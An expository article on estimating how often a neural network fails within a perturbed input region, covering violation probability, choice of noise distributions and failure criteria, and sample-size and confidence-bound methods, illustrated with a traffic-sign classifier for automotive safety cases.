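# Estimating how often a neural network fails within an input region: sampling, confidence bounds and automotive safety evidence

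## What a probabilistic robustness estimate says

The probabilistic robustness of a neural network is the probability that its output remains acceptable when its input changes at random within stated limits. Engineers usually estimate it by drawing changed inputs, running the network on each and counting the failures. Some methods instead compute a bound on the probability from the network's weights. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on such methods from 2019 to 2024, most of them about networks that classify images. The question of how often failures occur comes from reliability engineering, where people expect some failures. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from formal verification, where people try to prove that failures cannot happen.

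### A traffic-sign classifier behind a noisy camera

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest between verification tools, describes three classifiers that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. One takes images of 48 by 48 pixels, has 905,120 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reaches 95.28% accuracy on the German signs.

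Suppose a car uses a network of this kind to read speed limits. Its camera sensor is noisy, so two exposures of the same sign in the same light differ slightly in almost every pixel. Such a small change is called a perturbation. One photograph of a 50 km/h sign consists of 6,912 numbers (48 × 48 pixels in three colours), each from 0 to 255. Suppose the noise can move each number up or down by at most 5. The input region is the set of all images the noise can produce from this photograph. Each number has 11 possible values, so the region contains about 10^7198 images (somewhat fewer if some pixels are already close to black or white), which is too many to run the network on all of them.

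### Asking whether any input fails

Worst-case verification aims to determine whether the region contains even one failing input. A verification tool can do this by finding such an input, called a counterexample, or by proving that none exists. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now work in much the same way. They carry upper and lower limits on the pixel values through the network layer by layer, and if the resulting limits on the scores are too loose to decide, they split the problem into smaller ones and try again. A successful proof covers all 10^7198 images, which sampling cannot do.

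Complete verification is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network is unlikely to exist. In the 2025 contest, the winning tool settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 of them by proof, but every question had a time limit. Whoever proposed a set of questions chose the limits, which could total at most six hours for the set. Each traffic-sign question, meaning one network, one photograph and one perturbation radius, had at most 480 seconds. One participating team remarked that a single question can take several days. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen proposes 60 questions about six networks trained to be provably robust, and reports that complete verification of these networks is still very demanding. He argues that gains in training have limited practical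 value if establishing the guarantees takes too much computation.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) object that the yes-or-no question of whether any input makes a network fail takes too much computation to answer, and that once a tool has found a counterexample, the answer gives no idea of how robust the network is. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Training such a network to have no failing inputs is almost certainly infeasible, and the network will probably be too large for a proof anyway, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it.

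### The violation probability

Webb and colleagues asked how often a network fails within an input region, instead of whether any failure exists there. Their definition needs a failure criterion, which sorts inputs into failures and non-failures, and a perturbation distribution, which fixes how likely each perturbed image is.

For a classifier the failure criterion can be a margin. Write $z_i(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $i$ on image $x$, and $c$ for the correct class. Then

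$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\,\big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big)$$

is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. If the clean photograph of the sign scores 7.1 for "50" and 4.3 for the runner-up "80", then $s = -2.8$ and the answer is right. If a noisy copy scores 5.2 for "50" and 5.9 for "80", then $s = 0.7$ and the copy counts as a failure. A tie, $s = 0$, counts as a failure too.

With $q(x)$ for the density of the perturbation distribution, the violation probability is

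$$p = \Pr_{X \sim q}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\; q(x)\, dx.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing image and 0 for any other, so the integral is the share of the distribution that lies on failing images. Zhao interprets the same quantity, p, as the fraction of independently drawn perturbed images that fail, in the limit of infinitely many draws. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − p. The definition is still in use, though its name varies. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses the same integral under the name "probabilistic vulnerability".

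If every image in the traffic-sign region is equally likely, p is the proportion of images that fail. A network with p = 0.001 has about 10^7195 failing images around that one photograph, yet both it and a network with a single failing image would fail worst-case verification. A proof that no input fails implies p = 0, but p can also be 0 when some inputs fail, if the distribution assigns them no probability.

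*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two views can differ on the same networks. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of the test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a program that searches for failing perturbations. When the researchers instead perturbed the correctly classified photographs at random, by up to 8/255 of the pixel range, the label stayed right 97.64% of the time, for an average p of about 2.4%. For roughly nine in ten of these photographs, at least 99% of the random copies kept the right label, so the remaining tenth produced most of the failures, a difference between photographs that the attack results alone don't show.

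Training the same architecture on attacked images did not eliminate worst-case failures either. The resulting network classified 83.83% of the test set correctly without attack and 46.34% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeded on about 45% of the images that the network otherwise got right. Random perturbations left 99.63% of its correct answers unchanged.

The failure probability p is not the right measure for every purpose. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Someone who puts tape on a road sign to fool a car chooses the perturbation, and a region where one image in a billion fails can still contain many failures to choose from. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, therefore distinguish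 adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain or transmission errors. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause failures, so p is a sensible measure for the camera in the example.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

Test reports contain statements such as "at most 0.1% of perturbed images fail, with 95% confidence". The two percentages have different meanings.

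"Perturbed images" refers to both the input region and the perturbation distribution. A reader needs to know which photograph the tester started from and how the noise was distributed, since a different distribution over the same region gives a different p. "Fail" refers to the failure criterion, which might count any wrong class as a failure, or only a reading above the true speed limit.

"At most 0.1%" is an upper confidence bound on p, the network's failure probability. The tester calculated it from a sample, and it can differ from the failure rate in that sample. In the simplest case, the tester drew 2,995 perturbed images independently and saw no failures. The observed failure rate was zero, but the bound is 0.1% because a network with p = 0.001 would get through 2,995 draws without a failure just under 5% of the time.

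"With 95% confidence" describes the sampling procedure. The confidence level, written 1 − δ, is the share of repetitions, each with fresh draws, in which the procedure would give a true bound. Here δ is 0.05. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each draw their own 2,995 images for the same network, and its true p is 0.11%, slightly above the stated bound of 0.1%. About 37 of them will see no failure and will publish a false sentence in good faith. The others will see at least one failure and arrive at a higher bound. If the true p were 0.01%, the sentence would be true, but about a quarter of the laboratories would see a failure and could not write it.

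Readers commonly misread the sentence in two ways. Some take it to mean that 95% of the images pass, which confuses δ with p. Others take it to mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below 0.1%. The second misreading is more tempting, but once the network, the distribution and the failure criterion are fixed, p is a fixed number that either lies below 0.1% or does not. Bayesian statisticians can give p itself a probability, but they must first specify which values were plausible before the test, and the answer depends partly on that choice.

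For the same set of draws, a higher confidence level also gives a higher bound on the failure rate. The same 2,995 draws without a failure support both "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence" and "at most 0.23%, with 99.9% confidence". A bound is therefore incomplete without its confidence level, and a high confidence level doesn't mean that the network is good.

### Estimate, statistical bound, guaranteed bound

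Suppose the tester draws 10,000 noisy copies of the sign and the network fails on 3 of them. The best single estimate of p is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, but the true value may well be higher. The 95% upper confidence bound from the same 3 failures is just under 0.08%, which allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually few failures. If the test were repeated many times, a bound calculated this way would fall below the true p in at most 5% of repetitions.

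In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues estimate robustness from 100 perturbations of each photograph. That is enough to compare averages across thousands of photographs, but it gives little information about any single one. A photograph with failure probability p = 0.001 would show no failure in 100 draws about nine times in ten.

More draws reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Webb and colleagues ran plain sampling on a small collision-detection network for which exact methods had already shown that 172 of the specified properties have counterexamples. With ten billion draws per property, sampling still found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. An estimate of zero therefore does not prove that p is zero, although a single failing draw is enough to prove that failing inputs exist.

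A guaranteed bound has no confidence level because it doesn't rely on random samples. The analyst computes from the network's weights how much of the perturbation distribution could lead to a failure. Zhao describes an early method of this type, PROVEN, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input and then bounds the probability that the enclosure reaches the failing side. Such bounds are loose because the analysis has to count whatever it cannot rule out as a possible failure. They also depend on the assumed distribution, so if the camera's real noise is different, the guarantee does not apply to it.

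A formal guarantee also depends on the software that produces it. In the main track of the 2025 contest, two tools built on formal methods gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a counterexample in 7 cases between them under the strict rule. SobolBox, which samples the region, refines the extremes it finds and may then report a property as proved, had 55 such cases. Its entry in the contest report describes its "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that failed on one machine and passed on another because of rounding. Papers in this literature use the word "guarantee" for results of all these strengths, and the quickest way to tell which kind a paper offers is to check whether it states a δ.

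### Why a safety case wants a number

Before a carmaker puts a driving function on the road, it assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. An assessor has to be able to follow the argument from the top claim about the vehicle down to single test results. For a function that reads signs, the carmaker has to argue that harmful failures are rare enough, because nobody could support the claim that the classifier never fails. This requires a failure rate and a tolerable limit to compare it with. Zhao treats reliability in safety-critical systems as a quantitative claim, which engineers express in failures per hour, per demand or, for vehicles, per mile.

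A violation probability p still has to be converted into such a rate. If p is 0.1% and the noise in successive frames is independent, a camera running at 30 frames per second will produce about one misread frame for every 33 seconds the sign is in view. Whether this matters depends on the rest of the car, which may compare successive frames or check the reading against a map. Safety is a property of the whole system, as Zhao insists. So p counts as evidence about the system only if the perturbation distribution is drawn from the conditions in which the car will operate, the failure criterion from the errors that can do harm, and the size of the region from the system's specification.

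## Choosing the region, the perturbation distribution and the failure criterion

Before sampling, the tester has to choose the input region, the perturbation distribution and the failure criterion. Two testers who choose differently can correctly report values of the failure probability p that differ a thousandfold, even for the same network and photograph.

### Noise on every pixel value

Most of the methods Zhao lists change pixel values directly. Their input region is a norm ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance of the clean one. Under the L∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so the traffic-sign region of ±5 is an L∞ ball of radius 5. Under the L2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Webb and colleagues used uniform noise, which gives every image in an L∞ ball the same probability.

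Uniform noise in a norm ball is easy to state and reproduce. It also covers the same region as a worst-case verification tool, so a tester can compare the two results. But it produces a narrow range of images. The noise changes each of the 6,912 values independently, so the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the average brightness of the traffic-sign photograph hardly ever shifts by more than about 0.1 of a grey level. A slightly longer exposure would produce something like an image in which every value is 5 higher. That image is also in the region, but uniform sampling will practically never draw it.

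Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Small changes are then more common than large ones, which is closer to the electronic noise of a real sensor. The region has no sharp edge because a change of any size is possible, so σ sets the scale of the changes instead of a radius. *PROVEN* (2018) lets the analyst specify the noise distribution but still limits the norm of the noise.

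### Changes with a physical cause

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, argue that pixel noise is too narrow a model, using the example of a camera that vibrates on a bumpy road and produces rotated or blurred images. If the edge of a sign moves by one pixel, some pixel values along it jump from black to white, far outside a region of ±5, although a person sees the same sign. *PRoA* therefore describes a perturbation as a function with a few parameters. For instance, the tester draws an angle and rotates the whole image by it.

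Several of these functions correspond to known camera faults. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe test tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that use Gaussian noise to represent electrical disturbance, motion blur for vibration, defocus blur for a change of focus, and missing pixels or lines for a failing sensor.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, test similar changes, but over different ranges. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the two papers chose these limits:

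| Change | *PRoA* | *CC-Cert* |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 35° either way | up to 10° either way |
| Shift | up to 30% of the image width | up to 20% of the image width |
| Scaling | 70% to 130% of the original size | 70% to 130% of the original size |
| Brightness and contrast | up to 30% each | up to 40% each |

The choice of range and the choice to combine changes both have large effects. Pautov and colleagues certified a photograph if the network classified it correctly and their upper bound on p was below 10⁻⁴. For an ordinarily trained network, 55.2% of the photographs passed under changes of brightness and 69.6% under changes of contrast, but none passed when both varied at once. A photograph misses the limit even if only one combination in a thousand fails, so most combinations may still be classified correctly. *PRoA* applied the same two changes together to another ordinarily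 trained network and certified about 84% of the photographs, but within ±30% and with a tolerance of p = 5%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the range and the tolerance.

The distribution within the range also affects p, and *PRoA* does not state one. Suppose a network misreads a sign whenever the rotation exceeds 25°, and the region allows up to 30° either way. Then p is about 17% if all angles are equally likely, but about 1% if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10°, cut off at 30°.

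### A changed output, a wrong output, a harmful output

The failure criterion that needs the least information counts a perturbed image as a failure if the network's output differs from its output on the clean photograph. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness this way, and *PROVEN* bounds the probability of the same event. The criterion requires no labels, so a carmaker can apply it to any recorded frame. It also separates the effect of the perturbation from mistakes the network would have made anyway.

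The drawback is that a consistently wrong network passes. A network that answers "50" to every image in the world has p = 0 around each of them. The less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 noisy copies of each of two photographs of a 50 km/h sign, one clean and one dirty, and gets these answers:

| | Clean sign | Dirty sign |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without noise | 50 | 80 |
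| Answers with noise | 9,970 × "50", 24 × "30", 6 × "80" | 9,990 × "80", 10 × "50" |
| Changed output | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Wrong output | 0.30% | 99.90% |
| Limit read too high | 0.06% | 99.90% |

By the first criterion the network does better on the dirty sign, which it misreads almost every time.

Published methods sometimes mix the two criteria. *PRoA* defines a failure as a departure from the true class, but its test compares the network's answer on each perturbed image with its answer on the original. The algorithm records whether the original answer was correct but doesn't use this in its verdict, so a network that gives the same wrong answer on the original and perturbed images would pass. *CC-Cert* makes the same comparison but counts an image only if the network also classified the original correctly, which excludes these consistent errors.

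Both papers also replace "the answer changed" with a stricter condition that is easier to bound. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image. For the answer to change, the probabilities of the top class and another class must close a gap of at least 2d, so at least one of them must move by d or more. The test therefore counts a failure whenever any class probability moves by d or more. This catches every changed answer, but it also counts some unchanged answers as failures. If the original scores 0.70 for "50" and 0.20 for "80", then d is 0.25, and a copy that scores 0.96 for "50" counts as a failure even though the network has become more confident in the right answer.

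Counting wrong outputs requires a correct label for each perturbed image. Like most researchers in this area, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) assume in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the clean image's label still applies. This is reasonable for mild noise but doubtful for the strongest blur in *PRoA*, under which an ordinarily trained network classified only 18.1% of randomly blurred photographs correctly. If a person can't read a blurred sign either, the correct label is "unreadable", and the region is large enough to include images that the original label no longer fits.

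For a vehicle, the errors that matter may be a small part of all errors. Reading 50 as 30 makes the car slow, while reading 50 as 80 can make it dangerous. The tester can put the harmful classes into a set H and use the margin

$$s_H(x) = \max_{i \in H} z_i(x) \;-\; \max_{j \notin H} z_j(x),$$

which is positive exactly when a harmful class wins. Webb and colleagues point to a network that chooses steering commands for an unmanned aircraft, with ten specified properties whose violation corresponds to events that cause collisions. A criterion of this kind gives the most relevant p, but it depends on an analysis of the whole vehicle. If the car brakes hard for a false "30" on a motorway, that error belongs in H as well.

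### A flat boundary five standard deviations away

The next example specifies all three choices and allows p to be computed exactly. The clean image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), the noise on each value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network fails if it predicts the wrong class. The decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from right to wrong, is flat and lies 5σ from the clean image.

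Write u for the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary and ε for the noise vector. Since the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise along u can carry the image across it. That part is

$$u \cdot \varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} u_i \varepsilon_i ,$$

a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i u_i^2 = \sigma^2$. The image fails when this variable reaches 5σ, so

$$p = \Pr(u \cdot \varepsilon \ge 5\sigma) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

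where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. About one noisy image in 3.5 million fails. A tester who draws a million images has a 75% chance of seeing no failure at all.

The noise vector has an expected squared length of 3,072σ², so its length is typically √3072 σ, or about 55σ, and rarely differs from that by more than 2σ. This is eleven times the distance to the nearest failing image, which lies at 5σ. Random noise still almost never produces a failure, because it spreads its length over 3,072 perpendicular directions and typically moves the image only about 1σ along u.

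An attacker who can compute the network's gradients can find u and move the image 5σ along it. The root-mean-square change per pixel value is only 0.09σ, much fainter than the ordinary noise. If σ is 5 grey levels, that is less than half a level.

The attacker doesn't need to control every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that when the search is restricted to m randomly chosen directions out of d, the shortest perturbation that causes a failure is about √(d/m) times as long as in an unrestricted search. With 31 of the 3,072 directions, about 1%, the factor is 10, so this attacker would find a failure at about 50σ, still no longer than ordinary noise. With a single random direction, the factor is √d, or 55. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise if the boundary is roughly flat near the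 image.

The flat model is often a fair guide, even though real decision boundaries are curved. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which about 1% of noisy copies fail, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest failing image. For most images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that image was close to what the flat model predicts. In one example, 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle" under noise with σ = 0.08. A flat boundary would lie at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found a "poodle" at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the length of a typical noise vector, which was 31.4. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can be a poor guide to how close the others are.

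### Does it matter that an attacker could find the failure?

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that outside hostile settings, inputs come from non-adversarial distributions, and that a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable. Road noise, for example, is not chosen using the network's gradients. *PRoA* compares this to a wireless link, where engineers accept some lost messages if the losses are rare enough. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with claims about a system's security and probabilistic robustness with claims about its safety.

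Critics answer that a low failure probability p does not protect a network from attackers. In the flat-boundary example, p is very low, but anyone who can alter the input can make the network fail with a change smaller than the noise. Webb and colleagues grant that the nearest counterexample may matter more against an adversary. They also warn that sampling may miss the counterexamples entirely, because their total probability under the distribution may be zero or too small for the method to detect.

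Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks tend to improve together. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and training on attacked images each raised both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training had more effect on the noise level and attack training had more effect on the distance. This relationship does not justify inferring one kind of robustness from the other. A low p can support a claim about sensor noise, but a claim about tampering needs a separate attack test or proof.

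The critics also object that the distribution is an assumption, which is harder to answer. A tester who knows that road noise is not adversarial still doesn't know how it is distributed. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases, and suggest using a standard one, which they think still yields useful information. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many forms of natural variation also cause misclassification, and identifies this as a limitation of methods built on small perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimator for unknown perturbation distributions. A conservative estimate is probably the better choice when a tester has no data, but a tester can collect some for a camera.

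### Taking the distribution from the sensor

A tester can measure sensor noise by photographing a fixed scene many times and subtracting the average picture from each exposure, which leaves the noise. The tester repeats this at several light levels, temperatures and exposure settings, because noise usually changes with all of them. The pictures should be those the network receives, after the camera's denoising and compression, because these steps alter the noise and make neighbouring pixels vary together.

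A histogram of single pixel values is not enough. Suppose that in the flat-boundary example 1% of the noise variance comes from a brightness shift common to all pixels, and that u happens to be the direction in which the whole image gets brighter. Each pixel on its own would still show a bell curve with standard deviation σ. But the shared part adds up across the image where the independent part cancels, so the standard deviation along u rises from σ to

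$$\sigma\sqrt{0.99 + 0.01 \times 3072} \approx 5.6\,\sigma ,$$

and p rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to about 19%. The tester therefore has to estimate how pixels vary together as well as how much each one varies, and then check the fitted distribution against exposures that played no part in the fit.

The tester needs other records for physical changes. A motion sensor on the camera mount can supply the distribution of rotation angles, and exposure-control logs can supply the distribution of brightness. These data describe common disturbances better than rare ones. A thousand exposures give almost no information about a disturbance that occurs once in a million frames, which limits any safety claim that depends on a very small failure probability p.

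### Fixing the choices before the test

Awadid and Robert describe a process that rightly begins with a requirement stating how far the network's behaviour may deviate under a given intensity of perturbation. But if the result slightly exceeds that limit, the engineer may lower the intensity until the network passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much disturbance a network tolerates, but it is circular as an acceptance test, because the engineer has chosen the region because the network passed there, and lowering the intensity in the test does not reduce the disturbances on the road.

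Repeated attempts also undermine the confidence level. Suppose a tester tries 20 regions with fresh samples in each, and the true p is just above the permitted limit in all of them. At 95% confidence, each test has nearly a 5% chance of wrongly passing the network, so the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 64%. If the tester reports only the region that passed, readers cannot tell that the others failed. Changing the failure criterion or the permitted p after seeing the results also undermines the confidence level.

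The permitted p should come from the vehicle's requirements. *PRoA* uses 5% and calls it a widely accepted level in practice, but at 30 frames per second that allows 1.5 misread frames per second. A written test plan, dated before sampling begins, should state this threshold, the region, the distribution, the failure criterion, the confidence level and the rule for when to stop sampling. A written plan prevents inconsistencies such as the one in *PRoA*, which gives the range of its hue changes as ±π/2 beside the results and ±π/3 in the appendix, so a reader cannot tell which region the reported percentages describe. If the network fails and the engineers decide that a smaller region would be enough, they can write a new plan, with a reason based on the vehicle, and draw new samples, but the report should mention both tests.

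## Counting failures in a fixed number of samples

Once the test plan has fixed the region, the perturbation distribution and the failure criterion, the simplest test needs only a sample size N and a confidence level. The tester draws N independent samples, counts the failures, k, and calculates an upper confidence bound on p from N, k and the confidence level alone. The tester therefore does not need the network's weights, and a larger network lengthens the test only because each run takes longer.

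Every draw has the same probability p of producing a failure, so the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The formula holds even if the network always fails on one noisy copy and never on another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure probability of simulated vehicles and aircraft in the same way, except that each draw is a whole simulated run instead of an image.

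### Allowing no failures

A zero-failure test passes only if k = 0, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$. Let p₀ be the largest violation probability that the requirement permits. A network with p above p₀ should pass with probability at most δ. Since the chance of passing falls as p rises, it is enough to check the condition at p₀:

$$(1-p_0)^N \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

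For small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀, so N is about ln(1/δ)/p₀. At 95% confidence this is about 3/p₀, a shortcut called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| p₀ | N at 95% | N at 99% | Time for 95% at 1,000 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30 seconds |
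| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 | 8.3 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 299,573,226 | 460,517,017 | 3.5 days |

The sample size N grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in direct proportion to 1/p₀, so raising the confidence level adds relatively few samples. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies N by about 1.5, and even 99.9999% confidence that p is at most 10⁻³ takes only 13,809 samples. Lowering p₀ to 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes more than twice that many.

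This also makes it practical to test several failure criteria together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets separate limits for different kinds of error and suggests dividing the permitted δ among them if all the bounds must hold at once. With 20 criteria, each gets δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises N for p₀ = 10⁻³ from 2,995 to 5,989. The tester can use the same 5,989 images for all 20 criteria, because dividing δ this way works even if the failures are related.

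Researchers also use the rule to check verification tools. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests networks that a compiler has optimised. In 5,000 trials where "yes" would have been wrong, it never answered "yes", so the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong "yes" answers in such trials is 0.06%.

Without further assumptions, no method that draws from the perturbation distribution can reach the same bound with fewer samples. If a network with p = p₀ produces no failures in a sample, the tester cannot distinguish it from a network that never fails. Pautov and colleagues use fewer samples by adding an assumption. They certify photographs at p below 10⁻⁴ with 30 batches of 200 random copies, or 6,000 runs, where the zero-failure rule requires 29,956 at 95%. Their method uses the size of each change in the class probabilities and assumes that an exponential function of these changes has a standard deviation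 roughly equal to its mean. A network that fails abruptly on 2 images in 10,000 and barely reacts to the rest can violate that assumption. About 30% of the time, 6,000 draws will include none of its failures, and no calculation on those draws can detect them.

### A bound when some samples fail

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, gives an upper bound for any number of failures. The bound U is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

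$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

The method rules out any p larger than U because k or fewer failures would then be even less likely. For k = 0 the equation reduces to $(1-U)^N = \delta$, the zero-failure rule. At 95% confidence and for large N, the bound is about 3.0/N with no failures, 4.7/N with one, 6.3/N with two and 17/N with ten.

Mu and Lim (2025) use the same sum as a hypothesis test in *Get Global Guarantees*. They set p to the permitted limit, calculate the probability of at most k failures, and accept the network only if that probability is no greater than δ. With 2 failures in 30 samples and a limit of 1%, the probability is 0.9967, so the result provides no evidence that the network meets the limit.

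The normal approximation is unsafe here because it can set the upper bound too low. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, to the observed failure rate $\hat p = k/N$. With no failures, both terms are zero, so the upper bound is zero too. For the earlier example of 3 failures in 10,000, it gives 0.058%, well below the exact bound of 0.078%. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) uses a different approximation, the Wilson interval, for this reason. A computer can solve the Clopper–Pearson equation almost instantly, so a tester has little reason to approximate.

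More sampling can raise the upper bound. If the first 2,995 images pass and the next one fails, the 95% bound rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows such jumps in practice and notes that the lower bound stays at zero until a failure appears.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples

Hoeffding's inequality is another common way to choose a sample size. It limits the chance that the true p exceeds the observed rate by ε or more:

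$$\Pr(p \ge \hat p + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, N is about 1.5 million, or 500 times the 2,995 samples of the zero-failure test. The inequality gives a broader guarantee, because the margin of 10⁻³ applies whatever failure rate the tester observes. But if the network turns out to have no failures, most of those samples were unnecessary for supporting the claim "p is at most 10⁻³".

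The formula contains a square because the standard deviation of the observed rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the observed rate varies most. With p = 10⁻³ and 1.5 million samples, the actual standard deviation is only about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 40 times smaller than the margin. The Clopper–Pearson bound depends on the observed count, so it becomes much tighter when failures are rare.

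*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the two-sided version, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 9,500 samples, although the paper reports 10,362. Reducing ε to 10⁻³ would require 400 times as many samples.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, calculate how long this kind of estimation takes on a large image classifier. By their formula, deciding whether p is below 10%, with a tolerance of 10⁻³ and 99% confidence, takes over 55 million samples. At 70.9 milliseconds per image, that is more than 1,083 hours on one graphics processor. Part of the sample count comes from loose constants in the inequality they use. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 10.6 million samples for the same accuracy.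 They use the figure to argue for their own test, which stops early when p is far from the limit.

*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) avoids the 1/ε² term by testing only whether failures are rare. It requires N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1) samples, where ε is now the limit on p itself, and issues a certificate if a safety margin computed from the samples is not negative. For a limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, this is about 8,000 samples, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires but far fewer than 1.5 million.

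### Estimating a small p to within 10%

Sometimes an engineer needs an estimate of p instead of a bound, for example to compare two versions of a network. An error of 10⁻³ is useless if p is around 10⁻⁶, so the error has to be small relative to p. Dividing the standard deviation of the observed rate by p gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

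A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and the expected number of failures is Np. At p = 10⁻⁶, the tester therefore needs about 10⁸ samples, which takes 28 hours at 1,000 images per second. Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁶ with a zero-failure test takes only 3 million samples. Plain counting is impractical for much smaller probabilities, so testers use methods that make failures more common in the sample.

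### A good network can fail the test

The zero-failure test limits the chance of accepting a bad network, but it also rejects many good ones. At the minimum sample size, a network with violation probability p passes with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx \delta^{\,p/p_0}.$$

If p is a third of p₀, a 95% test passes the network only about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, p has to be about 28 times smaller than p₀. Raising the confidence level makes passing less likely, and at 99% the network with p = p₀/3 passes only 22% of the time.

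Allowing a few failures, with a correspondingly larger sample, helps good networks without relaxing the limit. Each row below describes a test for p₀ = 10⁻³ at 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Samples (rounded) | Chance of passing if p = p₀/3 | Chance of passing if p = p₀/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 86% | over 99.9% |
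| 10 | 16,960 | 97% | over 99.9% |

An automotive example allows far more failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a test of stop-sign recognition on 100,000 images, which the network passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. With 148 misses, the most allowed, the observed failure rate is 0.148% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.17%. The bound is close to the observed rate because the number of failures is large.

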